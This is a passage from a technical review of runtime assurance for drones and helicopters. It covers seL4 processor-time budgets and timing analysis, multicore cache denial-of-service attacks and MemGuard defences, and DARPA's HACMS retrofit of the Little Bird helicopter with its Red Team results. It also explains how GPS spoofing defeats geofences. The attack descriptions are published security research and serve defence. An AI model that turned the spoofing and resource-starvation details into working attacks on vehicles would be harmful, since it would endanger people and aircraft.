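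The kernel's proofs do not cover drivers, and a driver's correctness depends on the hardware maker's description of the device. The team found errors even in the makers' informal data sheets. One seL4 timer driver ran 33% slower than real time and another nearly 10% slower. With the first driver, a monitor meant to run every 100 milliseconds would run every 133 milliseconds at best, and the car would travel another metre between checks. The timer driver therefore belongs in the trusted computing base for timing, even though it never accesses the monitor's data.

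Fixed time slots, as in ARINC 653 and seL4's domain schedule, stop a busy driver from using the monitor's time. Lyons and colleagues object that the driver may wait a long time to handle an interrupt, and that other programs cannot use time that a partition leaves idle. A small vehicle with one processor may not have processor time to spare.

### Attacking a drone's fallback from a container

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems*, tested several defences on a flying quadcopter. Its computer was a Raspberry Pi 3, a small, cheap board with four processor cores. The untrusted controller ran in a container, which isolates programs from the rest of a Linux system but shares its kernel. The monitor and recovery controller ran outside the container, on the host system.

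The team limited three resources:

- **Processor time.** The container had one core and could not use the other three or raise its own priority.
- **Memory traffic.** A Linux module called MemGuard limited how much each core could read from main memory in a given time.
- **Communication.** The container had no access to the sensors, the motors or the Internet. It received sensor data and returned motor commands over an internal network link, and the host limited the rate of messages.

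The monitor switched to the recovery controller if no commands arrived for too long, or if the drone's tilt or heading strayed too far from its target. It also shut down the thread that received the container's commands, so the container could not take back control by sending more.

In one attack on the drone in flight, a program in the container did nothing but access memory as fast as it could. Without MemGuard, the drone began to drift and crashed shortly afterwards. With MemGuard, it wobbled and then steadied. This is the most informative result because the hostile program never ran on the recovery controller's cores, so giving the controller its own cores did not protect it without MemGuard.

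In another test, the container flooded the host with messages. The drone flew in widening circles until the tilt rule triggered and the recovery controller steadied it. The limit on the message rate was not enough by itself, and the drone needed room to circle until the monitor responded. In a third test, the attacker shut down the untrusted controller, and the monitor detected that its messages had stopped and switched to the recovery controller.

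The paper shows only one flight for each case, indoors, with motion-capture cameras supplying the drone's position. No test had a program compete for the recovery controller's own cores. Chen and colleagues assumed that an attacker could not break out of the container, although the container and the recovery controller depended on the same Linux kernel. They recommended a verified kernel for the host but knew of no autopilot hardware that worked with one. They left for future work a proof that the recovery controller meets its deadlines.

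### Contention between processor cores

Later work explained why a program on one core can slow another core so severely. Each core has a small private cache, a fast store for recently used data, and the cores usually share a larger one. The shared cache tracks unfinished requests to main memory in a few small buffers. When one of these buffers fills, the cache cannot serve any core, even with data it already holds, until main memory completes enough requests to free space in the buffer.

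Bechtel and Yun (2019), in *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore*, measured the effect on four small boards. On a Raspberry Pi 3, the same type of board as the drone's, programs with no special privileges, writing to memory from three cores, made a program on the fourth run up to 346 times slower.

Dividing the shared cache between the cores stopped the attackers from pushing out the victim's data, and cut its cache miss rate from 20.25% to 0.32%. But the cores still shared the buffers, and the victim slowed down about as much as before.

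The 346-fold figure comes from a victim program designed to use the shared cache constantly. Among more realistic programs, an image-processing benchmark ran 81 times slower. At that rate, a monitor check that normally takes 20 milliseconds would take 1.6 seconds, longer than the time assumed in the attack on the car. Small programs from a set of embedded benchmarks ran at most 5.4 times slower, because most of their data fitted in the private cache. A small monitor is therefore easier to protect from starvation, as well as easier to verify, but one that searches a terrain map or processes images is vulnerable to starvation.

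Bechtel and Yun's defence extends MemGuard, which originally counted only requests for data missing from the shared cache. They added a separate, stricter limit on writes, which fill the buffer that caused the worst slowdowns. Limiting writes to 100 megabytes a second reduced the 345-fold slowdown in that test to 1.34-fold, and limiting them to 50 megabytes a second reduced it to 1.2-fold. The limits hardly slowed most ordinary programs, which did not use memory heavily enough to reach them. With the 100-megabyte limit, a designer could allow about 27 milliseconds for a 20-millisecond check, although the measured slowdown is not a proven maximum.

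Defences built for known attacks may not stop other attacks. *Memory-Aware Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore Real-Time Systems* (Bechtel and Yun, 2020) describes programs that took account of how the hardware arranges memory and caused slowdowns of up to 56 times on more complex processors, even with a partitioned cache.

The defence slows programs only slightly if engineers set it up well. MemGuard gives each core an allowance of memory traffic, pauses a core that uses it up, and renews the allowance at regular intervals. Shorter intervals give finer control but interrupt programs more often. Earlier researchers reported that MemGuard slowed a program by a factor of 1.79 with an interval of 32 microseconds. Chen, Yun and Mancuso (2026), in *Revisiting MemGuard Overhead*, traced most of this slowdown to an old version that handled the timer for all the cores on one core,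 where the earlier researchers had also run their test program. They found that the current version slowed the program by a factor of 1.09, but they still describe interference between cores as an open challenge.

A memory limit must also be protected from the attacker. MemGuard is part of the Linux kernel, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can switch it off. Running the monitor and the untrusted controller on a single core, which seL4's proofs currently require anyway, avoids interference from other cores but gives up their computing power.

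### Processor-time budgets in seL4

seL4's mixed-criticality configuration, known as MCS, is a version of the kernel for computers that run critical and less critical software together. It limits how much time a thread may use, as well as how urgently the thread runs. In the standard kernel, a high-priority thread that never waits can keep every thread below it from running. In the MCS kernel, a thread needs a capability to a "scheduling context" to run at all. The scheduling context holds a budget C and a period T, and the thread may use at most C microseconds of processor time in any T microseconds. A thread that has used up its budget stops being eligible to run, whatever its priority.

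The limit applies to every interval of length T, not only to periods that start at fixed times. Otherwise a thread could save its budget until the end of one period and then keep running on the next period's budget. According to seL4's *MCS Extensions*, if a thread runs for n microseconds from time t, the kernel returns those n microseconds to it at time t + T.

Heiser gives an example with a control loop that runs every 100 milliseconds and needs 20 milliseconds of processor time. A network driver has a higher priority, but its budget is 2 microseconds in every 10. Let R be the longest time the loop takes to finish, let L be the processor time it needs, and let the driver use its whole budget as early and as often as it can. Then R is the smallest solution of:

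R = L + ⌈R/T⌉ × C

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of periods. With L = 20 milliseconds, the solution is 25 milliseconds, the figure used for the car's monitor. The budget limits R, which would otherwise be unbounded. However hard an attacker floods the network, the driver will lose packets but this delay will not grow.

The scheduling context limits how much processor time a thread can use but does not guarantee it that much. The kernel does not check whether the budgets total more than the available time, because Lyons and colleagues wanted designers to be able to share out spare time. The monitor's guarantee therefore comes from the limits on every thread that can run ahead of it. By one well-known test, every thread finishes within its period if threads that run more often have higher priority and the fractions C/T for all threads total less than about 69%. The control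 loop and the driver together use 40%.

By default, a thread that the kernel interrupts more than twice in a period can lose the rest of its budget until the next period. An attacker who can trigger frequent interrupts might use this to deprive a monitor with a tight budget of processor time. The designer can let the kernel keep more records of unused time, or set the monitor's budget equal to its period, which removes the limit on its processor time. The second option is safe only if there is good evidence that the monitor cannot run forever.

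The monitor can also be delayed if it shares a service, such as a logger, with the untrusted controller. In seL4's MCS kernel, a service can run on its caller's budget. If the untrusted controller's budget runs out halfway through a request, the service stops and the monitor may have to wait. The kernel can notify a separate handler when a budget runs out, and the handler can cancel the request. A monitor that shares no services with untrusted code avoids this problem.

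Lyons and colleagues tested the budgets on an Intel processor. A Linux virtual machine, which had a higher priority than a small server that answered network messages, ran a program that used all the processor time it could get. They gave the virtual machine between 1 and 10 milliseconds of every 10. Up to 9 milliseconds, the server's longest delay in answering matched the budget. At 10 milliseconds, the virtual machine had the whole processor, and the server missed its deadlines. The budgets made switching between threads 38% slower on this processor and 45% slower on an Arm board, although the kernel avoids most such switches when threads exchange messages.

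The right to set budgets is a capability. Any code that holds it can take processor time from the monitor, so the program that sets up the system should delete it or withhold it from untrusted code.

### What the MCS proof covers

In June 2026 Proofcraft finished proving the functional correctness of the MCS kernel on RISC-V. The specification includes the rules for processor-time budgets, so a hostile program cannot exploit a coding mistake in the kernel to exceed its budget. Proofcraft is now porting the proof to 64-bit Arm under DARPA's PROVERS program.

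The June result does not extend the integrity and confidentiality theorems to the MCS kernel. For now, the MCS kernel offers budgets but has fewer proofs, so a designer who wants the integrity theorem uses the standard kernel with a domain schedule.

The proof doesn't guarantee timing either. Sillitoe and colleagues explain that verification shows that a kernel behaves as specified, but "not necessarily that it does so in time". The kernel finishes most system calls without interruption, so if a hostile program makes a slow one just before the monitor is due to run, the monitor has to wait. Calculating δ therefore requires the worst-case execution time, an upper limit on how long a piece of code can take.

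Measuring the code is not enough, because an attacker may find a slower case than the testers did. An analysis tool instead works from the program's binary instructions. It divides them into blocks and maps every path from one block to the next. A model of the processor supplies the longest time cᵢ that block i can take, including time lost when data is missing from the caches. If xᵢ is the number of times block i runs, the worst-case execution time is the largest possible value of:

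c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ

The values of xᵢ must match a path the program could follow. The analysis also needs a limit on how many times each loop repeats, and its bound on execution time is needlessly high unless the tool can rule out impossible paths. The seL4 team proved such facts about the C code and carried them over to the binary.

Researchers completed this analysis for seL4 on 32-bit Arm in 2011, the first for any kernel with memory protection. It later became unusable because the analysis tool lost its maintainers and Arm stopped publishing how long its instructions take. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues, 2026) reports that seL4 consequently "lost any hard real-time guarantees".

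The team has now run a different tool, Heptane, on the complete MCS kernel for RISC-V. It reported a worst case of about 21 million processor cycles for a system call. On a processor running at one billion cycles a second, that would take 21 milliseconds, in which the car would travel 0.63 metres. But the team had entered placeholder values, such as ten repetitions for every loop, and calls the numbers "currently fairly meaningless". Heiser's article, published in March, describes the analysis as re-established. That is true of the method, but it has not yet produced meaningful limits.

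To get real limits, the researchers are working from the published design of CVA6, an open-source RISC-V processor. They simulate each part of the processor to estimate its longest delay, then use a model checker to prove that the delay can never be longer. They expect to finish in the first quarter of 2027. Some kernel loops have no fixed limit because they depend on how many threads are waiting, so their limits will depend on how each system is set up.

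Designers can shorten the worst case by withholding capabilities. Trustworthy Systems' *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4* notes that destroying kernel objects tends to take longest, and a vehicle's software may never need to do it after startup. If no untrusted program has the right to destroy objects, designers can leave that operation out of δ. The group still needs a method for combining the kernel's limits with the budgets and priorities of a whole system, to prove that a critical program meets its deadlines even when untrusted programs interrupt it.

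## What did the HACMS tests on the Little Bird helicopter show?

DARPA's HACMS program applied seL4, and the tools that turn a design into partitions, to real vehicles. It began in August 2012 and ran for three 18-month phases. DARPA hired professional penetration testers, known as the Red Team, to attack the vehicles before the work started and again as it progressed.

The researchers tried each technique first on a vehicle that every research group could study. Engineers with access to a restricted vehicle then repeated the work on that one. For aircraft, the open vehicle was a hobby quadcopter and the restricted one was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter.

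In *The HACMS program* (2017), Fisher, Launchbury and Richards describe the threat model they set as the program's managers. It assumed that attackers had no physical access to the vehicle but knew everything about it, including its source code, and that the hardware worked correctly. The program concentrated on remote attacks because one attacker can launch them against many vehicles at once.

### The helicopter before the conversion

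The Little Bird has two main computers. The mission computer translates the ground station's messages into the helicopter's own format and manages the camera. Its software was a single Linux application with 87,000 lines of C++. The flight computer reads the sensors and moves the controls. It had 20,000 lines of C in one loop that ran 50 times a second. Boeing later doubled the size of this code by moving it to VxWorks, a commercial real-time operating system.

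At the start of the program, the Red Team had six weeks with the vehicles, their documentation and their source code. Cofer and colleagues report that the team compromised the Little Bird within an hour through configuration and memory problems in third-party software. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the attackers could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they chose.

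The quadcopter was no harder to break into. While it was flying, the Red Team connected to it, ordered it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the quadcopter themselves. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* describes the break-ins as welcome, because the researchers could then test whether their software stopped the same attackers.

The baseline assessment also exposed a weakness in how the Little Bird handled ground stations. NATO's protocol lets any number of stations receive data from the aircraft. Without a limit, an attacker could add stations until sending them data took up the whole radio link.

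### The seismic retrofit

Boeing's engineers did most of the conversion, with help from the researchers. John Launchbury, one of the DARPA managers, named the method a "seismic security retrofit", after the practice of strengthening an existing building against earthquakes. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes four steps:

1. Engineers put the whole existing system, Linux included, into one virtual machine on top of seL4. This adds no security, because an attacker who takes over Linux still controls everything the computer does, but it makes the next step possible.
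2. They split the software into several virtual machines and connect them only where they need to communicate. More partitions give stronger isolation, but they also cost more engineering work and more time spent passing messages.
3. They replace the most important virtual machines with small programs that run directly on seL4. This removes a complete copy of Linux from each of those partitions.
4. They assess the whole system from the isolation between the parts and the quality of each part.

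The Little Bird's original mission computer used a Pentium M processor, which lacked the virtualization hardware that seL4 requires. Boeing replaced it with an Intel Core i7, and seL4 was running on the helicopter's hardware by March 2014.

In Phase 2, Boeing divided the mission software into a flight part and a camera part. Because the flight part was more critical, Boeing rewrote it in Ivory, the memory-safe language described earlier. It left the camera software mostly unchanged in a Linux virtual machine and put the data recorder in another. Boeing had limited resources for rewriting code, and the two virtual machines also gave the Red Team a place from which to attack the rest of the system.

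The engineers simplified the existing C++ flight software, for example by giving every data structure a fixed size, and then translated it into Ivory. This removed whole classes of memory error, but a mistake in the old logic could survive the translation.

Two new components stood between the radio and the flight software:

- The authentication component decrypts each message and discards any that did not come from an authorised ground station. Boeing left the ground station's own software alone and put a small program between it and the radio to do the station's half of the work.
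- The authority manager checks that the station has the right level under NATO's protocol for the command it sends. Only one station at a time may control the camera, and only one may navigate the aircraft.

Phase 3 extended the work to the flight computer. Boeing used Ivory to rewrite the outer control loop, which steers the helicopter along its route, and the code that exchanges data with other devices. The inner loop, which keeps the helicopter stable, remained in the original C.

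| Stage | Mission computer | Flight computer |
|---|---|---|
| Before HACMS | One C++ application on Linux | One loop in C |
| Phase 1 | The same software and Linux in one virtual machine on seL4 | No HACMS software |
| Phase 2 | Authentication, authority checks and part of the flight software in Ivory; the rest in Linux virtual machines | No HACMS software |
| Phase 3 | Flight software in Ivory, with a geofence; camera and data recorder still in Linux virtual machines | Outer loop and device code in Ivory; inner loop in the original C; VxWorks underneath |

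The first two flights with the converted mission computer took place on 21 and 24 July 2015. They tested whether the helicopter still flew properly, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in its handling.

### The geofence as a runtime assurance system

Authentication and authority checks establish who sent a command, but not whether it is safe to obey. The geofence that Boeing added in Phase 3 checks where the command would take the helicopter, which makes it the part of the HACMS Little Bird most like a runtime assurance system.

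The geofence is a two-dimensional rectangle on the map. When a ground station uploads a route, the mission computer rejects it if it would leave the rectangle. During flight, the geofence also keeps checking the helicopter's position and velocity. If the helicopter is about to cross the boundary, the geofence overrides the current command and makes the helicopter loiter inside.

The second check is needed because two of the four navigation modes have no route to inspect in advance. In autopilot mode, the operator sets the heading, airspeed and altitude directly. In "slave to sensor" mode, the helicopter circles the point on the ground where the camera is aimed, so the camera software effectively steers the aircraft.

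In runtime assurance terms, the untrusted controller is whatever chooses the next destination, which may be a person or the camera software. The geofence is both the monitor and the switch, and loitering is the recovery manoeuvre. Loitering suits a helicopter particularly well because, unlike an aeroplane, a helicopter can stop in the air, so it can recover from almost any position inside the fence if it has enough room to slow down.

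Velocity matters for the same reason as in the example of the car and the wall. As an illustration, a helicopter that approaches the boundary at 30 metres per second and slows at 2 metres per second squared needs 225 metres to stop, and a one-second delay before it starts slowing raises this to 255 metres. A fence that ignored velocity would need a margin wide enough everywhere for the helicopter to stop from its top speed.

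A two-dimensional fence does nothing about altitude. The helicopter could hit the ground, or a hill inside the rectangle, without triggering the geofence.

It is also unclear what was proved about the geofence. Fisher and colleagues state that it was proved functionally correct, but Rockwell Collins names only two technologies for building the helicopter's new components. A proof-generating tool was used for the weight-on-skids function, and Ivory was used for most of the rest. Ivory alone does not show that a geofence computes the right answer. The safest reading is that the geofence code was memory-safe and well tested, and that seL4 was meant to protect it from tampering.

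### The flight of 9 February 2017

The final demonstration took place near Boeing's site in Mesa, Arizona. Rockwell Collins describes two planned sorties, the first with the original software and the second with the HACMS software. Each attack was designed to test a different defence.

For the first attack, the Red Team built a tiny computer that posed as a USB keyboard when someone plugged it into the mission computer, in the socket where the data recorder normally stores its files. It then typed commands that made the camera fold away. The Little Bird can take its guidance from the camera, so losing the camera could force the crew to abandon the mission.

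Rockwell Collins reports that this attack succeeded against the original software, which had no barriers between its components. The company reports that against the HACMS software, the attack reached the data recorder's partition and went no further. *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (McKenna, 2017) gives the same explanation, from a briefing by Darren Cofer, who led the project at Rockwell Collins.

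The result is slightly weaker evidence of isolation than it sounds, because the design included a communication channel between the recorder's virtual machine and the camera's, and seL4 would have let messages pass between them. A virus written to exploit that channel would have been a harder test.

Boeing built the second attack, which imitated a camera that had arrived from its supplier with malicious software. Engineers changed the camera code to report a false aim point on Sawick Mountain, just outside the geofence, whenever the helicopter entered slave-to-sensor mode. Isolation cannot stop this attack because the camera is permitted to send aim points to the flight software. Only the geofence can keep the helicopter from following a false one across the boundary.

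The final report describes this part in the future tense, as a test plan would. The operator "will attempt" to upload a forbidden route, which the mission computer will reject. The operator will then select slave-to-sensor mode, and the geofence will make the helicopter loiter before it crosses the boundary. The report's conclusion nevertheless states that the Little Bird defeated both the USB attack and the supply-chain attack.

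Later accounts support that conclusion with less detail. Cofer and colleagues write that the upgraded software stopped both attacks in flight. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* adds that the helicopter flew its course autonomously and that the safety pilot did not touch the controls. Fisher and colleagues state that neither attack could push the helicopter outside its intended zone. Together, these accounts make it very likely that the geofence worked during the test. None of them gives the distance at which it triggered or how close the helicopter came to the boundary, which an engineer would need to judge the margin.

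The demonstration also covered only one false aim point, and the engineers whose software was being tested chose it in advance. An attacker would look for the combination of speed, wind and approach angle that the geofence handled worst.

DARPA's *HACMS* gives a more dramatic account, in which two test pilots were on board and the team was confident enough to risk their lives. The final report describes a less risky arrangement. The safety pilot could disable the autonomous system at any time, which kept the flight safe whatever happened to the mission software. As a further precaution, Boeing kept the compromised weight-on-skids function in the simulator rather than flying it.

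### The Red Team's assessments

The Red Team's longer assessments are better evidence than the staged attacks in flight because the attackers could choose what to try. Fisher notes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the testers attended design meetings.

The first assessment of new software involved only the quadcopter. According to DARPA, researchers had rewritten about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code by the end of Phase 1. They had proved that the software was memory-safe, that it would drop any malformed or unauthenticated message, and that the motor controller would eventually act on any valid message that reached the quadcopter. The Red Team had six weeks and full access to the source code, but failed to disrupt the quadcopter by radio. A penetration-testing expert at DARPA said it was probably "the most secure UAV on the planet".

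That quadcopter did not yet run seL4. Its only computer ran a small operating system called eChronos on a chip without memory protection, so nothing kept one program out of another's memory. The result is therefore evidence for memory-safe code and message checking, but it doesn't show whether partitions work.

Phase 2 tested the partitions. The researchers gave the quadcopter a separate mission computer with seL4 and ran ordinary camera software under Linux in a virtual machine, as on the Little Bird. The Red Team again tried to break in remotely. This time they also received root access (full administrator control) inside the Linux partition of each vehicle, so they could run any code there, as if they had already hacked the camera software.

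After six weeks, the Red Team had not broken in remotely, escaped from the partition, or disrupted the vehicles in any other way. In one test, the team attacked the quadcopter from inside its Linux partition during flight. The attack destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying.

Giving the attackers root access made the test much more useful. They could skip the first stage of an attack, which would eventually succeed against a standard copy of Linux, and spend all six weeks on the stage that the partitions were meant to stop. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the worst an attacker in the camera's partition should be able to do is send wrong data to the flight software, which checks what it receives.

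In the final quadcopter demonstration, in April 2017, the attackers failed to find the radio keys from inside the virtual machine, then started a program that copied itself without limit. This overloaded and crashed the virtual machine, which also cut off the attackers. The operator restarted it by radio and had the camera back within seconds. This is useful for a runtime assurance system because operators can recover the untrusted side without landing the aircraft or touching the trusted side.

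When Rockwell Collins wrote its final report, the Red Team was still working on the Phase 3 vehicles but had found no significant exploitable vulnerability in the parts that HACMS protected. Cofer and colleagues quote the Red Team's final report, which described the vehicles as "resilient against most forms of attack", to a degree that the team had rarely seen even in finished military systems. Among the formally verified components that the team assessed, "no memory corruption failures, mathematical operation faults, or security isolation compromises were identified".

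The first statement covers only "most forms of attack", and the second covers only the verified components. Those components never included the camera software, the data recorder or the two copies of Linux they ran on.

### The DEF CON challenge

In August 2021, DARPA brought the quadcopter to DEF CON, a hacking convention in Las Vegas, and invited anyone to attack it. Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that nobody succeeded, according to DARPA program manager Raymond Richards. Gernot Heiser (2021), who leads the seL4 research group, said the kernel had defeated the hackers "comprehensively" and called the result predictable.

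The convention challenge adds only a little to the Red Team's work. Flight safety rules required DARPA to disable the quadcopter's ability to fly. Neither the magazine nor Heiser reports how many people tried or how long they spent, and convention visitors have much less time than professionals with six weeks. However, the challenge brought in a wider range of attackers, some of whom may have had ideas that the Red Team lacked.

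### Which proofs covered the kernel that flew?

seL4's proofs apply to particular configurations on particular processors, so the Little Bird's Core i7 needs a closer look. In 2017, only the standard kernel for 32-bit Arm had the full set of proofs, from the integrity theorem down to the binary code. The Little Bird had an x86 processor, and its kernel also hosted virtual machines.

During HACMS, the seL4 team was extending the proofs to 64-bit x86. It had finished proving that the executable specification matches the abstract specification. The next step, which connects the executable specification to the C code, still had gaps when Rockwell Collins wrote its report after the helicopter's last demonstration flight.

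| Kernel | Functional correctness by the end of HACMS | Integrity theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Standard 32-bit Arm kernel | Down to the binary | Yes |
| Quadcopter: 32-bit Arm with virtual machines | Down to the C code | No |
| Little Bird: x86 with virtual machines | At best, the specifications only | No |

No complete proof therefore covered the C code of the kernel that flew on the Little Bird. Now, nine years later, the x86 proof reaches the C code but still does not cover virtual machines or include the integrity theorem. Proofs covered more of the quadcopter's kernel, although the integrity theorem did not apply to it either.

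Some of the people involved made stronger claims. In Quanta Magazine's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016), Kathleen Fisher, who founded the program at DARPA, described a machine-checked proof that the Red Team could not leave its partition on the Little Bird. Rockwell Collins writes in its report that verification had removed the kernel from the helicopter's attack surface, except for attacks on the hardware, but another section of the report lists the x86 proof as unfinished.

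The proofs of the Arm kernel still provide some evidence about the x86 kernel, because the two share a design and a lot of code, and verification had already removed many defects from the shared parts. But about half of the code changed in the move from Arm to x86. Verification had uncovered many defects in the Arm kernel even after testing, so the new x86 code probably contained some too.

The code that handles virtual machines is a particular concern because the Red Team attacked from inside one. The USB attack raises a related concern because the unfinished x86 proof left out the IOMMU, which restricts devices that have direct access to memory.

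Fisher told Quanta Magazine that the Red Team's failure was "consistent with the theorem, but it's good to check". However, no theorem covered the Little Bird's kernel, so the Red Team's six weeks inside the Linux partition are the most direct evidence that the kernel's isolation held.

### The unverified flight computer

seL4 did not run on the PowerPC chip in the Little Bird's flight computer, so Boeing kept VxWorks. Its verification stopped at the mission computer. The flight software was a single component with three threads, so a fault in one thread could corrupt the others.

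Cofer and colleagues acknowledge that this was "not optimal", but defend it because the flight computer communicated with the outside world only through the mission computer. Rockwell Collins similarly defends leaving the inner loop unchanged. It argues that an attacker could reach the loop only through the outer loop or the device code, both of which Boeing had rewritten in Ivory.

The argument is reasonable for attacks that arrive by radio, since the attacker must first get past authentication, the authority manager and the flight software. It is less convincing for two other routes. The flight computer reads the satellite navigation receiver and the radar altimeter directly, and an attacker can interfere with their signals from outside. The two computers also exchange data over an Ethernet cable, and the flight computer receives that data through VxWorks' own network software. Nobody had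 verified that software, and developers had to set up the link by hand.

The consequence for the geofence is serious. The geofence can order the helicopter to loiter, but the flight computer has to carry out the order. The trusted computing base for the claim "the helicopter stays inside the fence" therefore includes:

- the geofence and the other flight software on the mission computer;
- the x86 version of seL4 and its configuration;
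- the network link between the computers;
- VxWorks and all the software on the flight computer, including the original inner loop;
- the sensors that supply position and velocity.

ASTM's standard for runtime assurance would require strong evidence for the recovery controller as well as the monitor. On the Little Bird, the recovery depended on flight software that had grown from about 20,000 to about 40,000 lines when Boeing moved it to VxWorks during the project. The original inner loop had flown before HACMS, but flight experience is evidence against random faults and provides little evidence of resistance to deliberate attacks.

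In the tests, a safety pilot made up for the missing assurance. Without one, the computer that flies the helicopter would be the weakest part of the protection.

### How much a failed attack proves

The Red Team's later failures are meaningful because its professional attackers, given the source code, had compromised the original Little Bird within an hour. After the conversion, attackers with the same access, plus root on one partition, failed to break the protected parts in six weeks, or about 240 working hours. The conversion made those parts at least a few hundred times harder for such a team to break.

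The team's failure does not rule out flaws in the software. Suppose the software contains one flaw that a team of this skill would take a year to find on average, with the same chance of finding it each week. The chance of missing it in six weeks is e^(−6/52), or about 89%. A government that wanted to capture the helicopter could fund more than a year of such work. Combining the assessments from different phases does not help much, because the software changed substantially between them and the last version contained code that the earlier teams had never seen.

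The assessments excluded some attacks. In the quadcopter's first assessment, the Red Team could not attack the hardware or touch the vehicle. The security requirements did not guarantee that messages would get through jamming. They also treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft, because the designers thought it wrong to limit in advance what a military operator may do. The project therefore did not aim to stop an attacker who steals an operator's identity, although the geofence would still limit where the helicopter could go.

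The program's leaders gave different accounts of how much they had shown. At the 2017 briefing that McKenna covered, Cofer said the team had proofs that its systems contained no vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit. His own project's reports do not support so broad a claim, because they list an incomplete kernel proof, unverified drivers and a commercial operating system on the flight computer. DARPA says the system "has yet to be successfully hacked". This is weak evidence that the Little Bird is secure, since Boeing owns the helicopter and very few people have had a chance to attack it. It is stronger evidence for the quadcopter, whose code anyone can download and study.

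Fisher and colleagues are more careful, stressing that a proof applies only if its assumptions hold and that its guarantee may be weaker than the user needs. They also defend leaving most software unverified, because partitions let a small amount of verified code protect the rest. Jeannette Wing of Microsoft Research, who was not part of the project, was also cautious about formal verification in general. She told Quanta Magazine that it was "ridiculous" to claim that an entire system is correct down to its circuits.

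*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes the attacks as a search for assumptions and interface problems that the researchers had missed, which is a better reason for them than confirming a proof. The project's record supports this view. The team's own engineers found a buffer overflow between two code generators, a driver that repeated its interrupts, and inconsistencies in how different tools measured time. All of these were in the connections between components or in code that no proof covered.

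## What can an attacker still do through inputs and commands the system accepts?

A kernel such as seL4 controls which components may send data to the monitor, but it cannot check whether the data are true or whether a permitted command will crash the vehicle. The falsified camera aim point on the Little Bird was such a command, and the geofence that guarded against it relied on the aircraft's position sensors. An attacker can falsify satellite navigation signals from outside the aircraft without touching its software.

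### A false position and an intact geofence

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from radio signals. Civilian GPS signals carry no proof of where they came from, so an attacker can spoof them by transmitting stronger counterfeit signals that the receiver follows instead. Jamming only obscures the signals with noise, so the receiver can at least report that it has lost its position.

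NASA's Safeguard is a good test case because its designers took unusual care over the geofence itself. *SAFEGUARD*, by Young, Dill and colleagues, describes a Simplex system for drones that runs on separate hardware from the autopilot. The operator loads the boundary before take-off. Safeguard adds two lines inside it, and moves them further in as the drone flies faster. At the warning line, it signals the autopilot to turn the drone back. At the terminate line, which is closer to the boundary, it triggers a separate mechanism that lands the drone or cuts its power.

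The team used formal methods to verify the boundary-detection algorithms. In one flight test, a drone headed for a no-fly zone at 8 metres per second and backed away after each of three warnings. When the autopilot ignored the warnings, the terminate signal made the drone land before it reached the zone.

A false position defeats a geofence like this even if every line of its code is correct. Suppose a drone approaches a straight boundary at speed v, brakes at rate a and has a reaction delay δ. The monitor triggers when the estimated distance to the boundary falls to:

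vδ + v²/2a + E

Here E is the designer's allowance for position error. At 8 metres per second, with a = 2 metres per second squared and a delay of half a second, the drone needs 4 + 16 = 20 metres to stop. If E is 10 metres, the monitor triggers at 30 metres.

If spoofing makes the estimate e metres too far inside the fence, the drone's true distance from the boundary is 30 − e metres when the estimate is 30. It still needs 20 metres to stop, so it crosses the boundary whenever e is greater than the allowance E, which is 10 metres here. With an error of 25 metres, it stops 15 metres outside. Speed and braking rate cancel out of this condition, so flying more slowly doesn't help, and only a larger allowance would.

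*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) notes that most defences ignore false offsets of up to 10 metres because they look the same as ordinary GPS error, so the allowance can't be much smaller. An offset of this size is often safe enough for a single drone, but drones in a swarm steer by each other's positions, so a small error in one can cause a collision between others.

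The attack can also continue after the drone has stopped. A recovery controller that loiters keeps the estimated position constant. If the attacker slowly shifts the false position north, the controller flies the drone south to compensate, while the position the geofence checks stays the same.

In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) demonstrated this effect on a small helicopter drone hovering about 60 feet above White Sands Missile Range, with a safety pilot standing by. The drone drifted in the opposite direction to the false movement. It took its height from an altimeter and ignored GPS height, but the researchers could still force it down because its software used GPS vertical speed to predict its next height. Extra sensors give little protection if the software combines their readings without checking whether they agree.

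Spoofing is now common in war. C4ISRNET's *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (2026) reports that Lithuania counted 36 Russian spoofing transmitters in May 2026, up from three at the start of 2025. Lithuania and Ukraine blame these transmitters for Ukrainian strike drones that strayed into NATO airspace, one of which hit an oil depot in Latvia. Russia denies steering the drones.

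### How far cross-checks limit the error

Checks against other sensors can limit how far a false position strays from the true one before it is detected. The table shows the largest error each check would miss, starting from a known position. The uncertainties in the first column are illustrative.

| Check on the satellite position | After 10 seconds | After 1 minute | After 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
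| Accelerometers with a constant error of 0.01 m/s² | 0.5 m | 18 m | 1,800 m |
| Doppler radar that measures ground speed to within 0.1 m/s | 1 m | 6 m | 60 m |
| Airspeed, with the wind uncertain by 3 m/s | 30 m | 180 m | 1,800 m |
| Independent position source accurate to 5 m | 5 m | 5 m | 5 m |

Inertial sensors are excellent for a few seconds but poor after a few minutes, because a small error in acceleration causes a position error that grows with the square of time. With an allowance of 10 metres, the accelerometers in the table would protect the fence for about 45 seconds. The table omits radar altimeters because they measure height, which can't be used to find horizontal position unless the drone can match the ground beneath it to a terrain map.

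Many navigation systems correct their inertial estimate with each satellite reading they accept, so an attacker can gradually shift the estimate that the check starts from. *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2024) proves that, under its assumptions, an attacker who falsifies only GPS can eventually cause any chosen deviation. Making the attack harder to detect slows it but does not limit the size of the deviation.

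Only the last row of the table bounds the error for a whole flight. Safeguard's prototype used a network of small ground transmitters as its second position source. If the two sources disagree, the monitor can use whichever puts the drone closer to the boundary.

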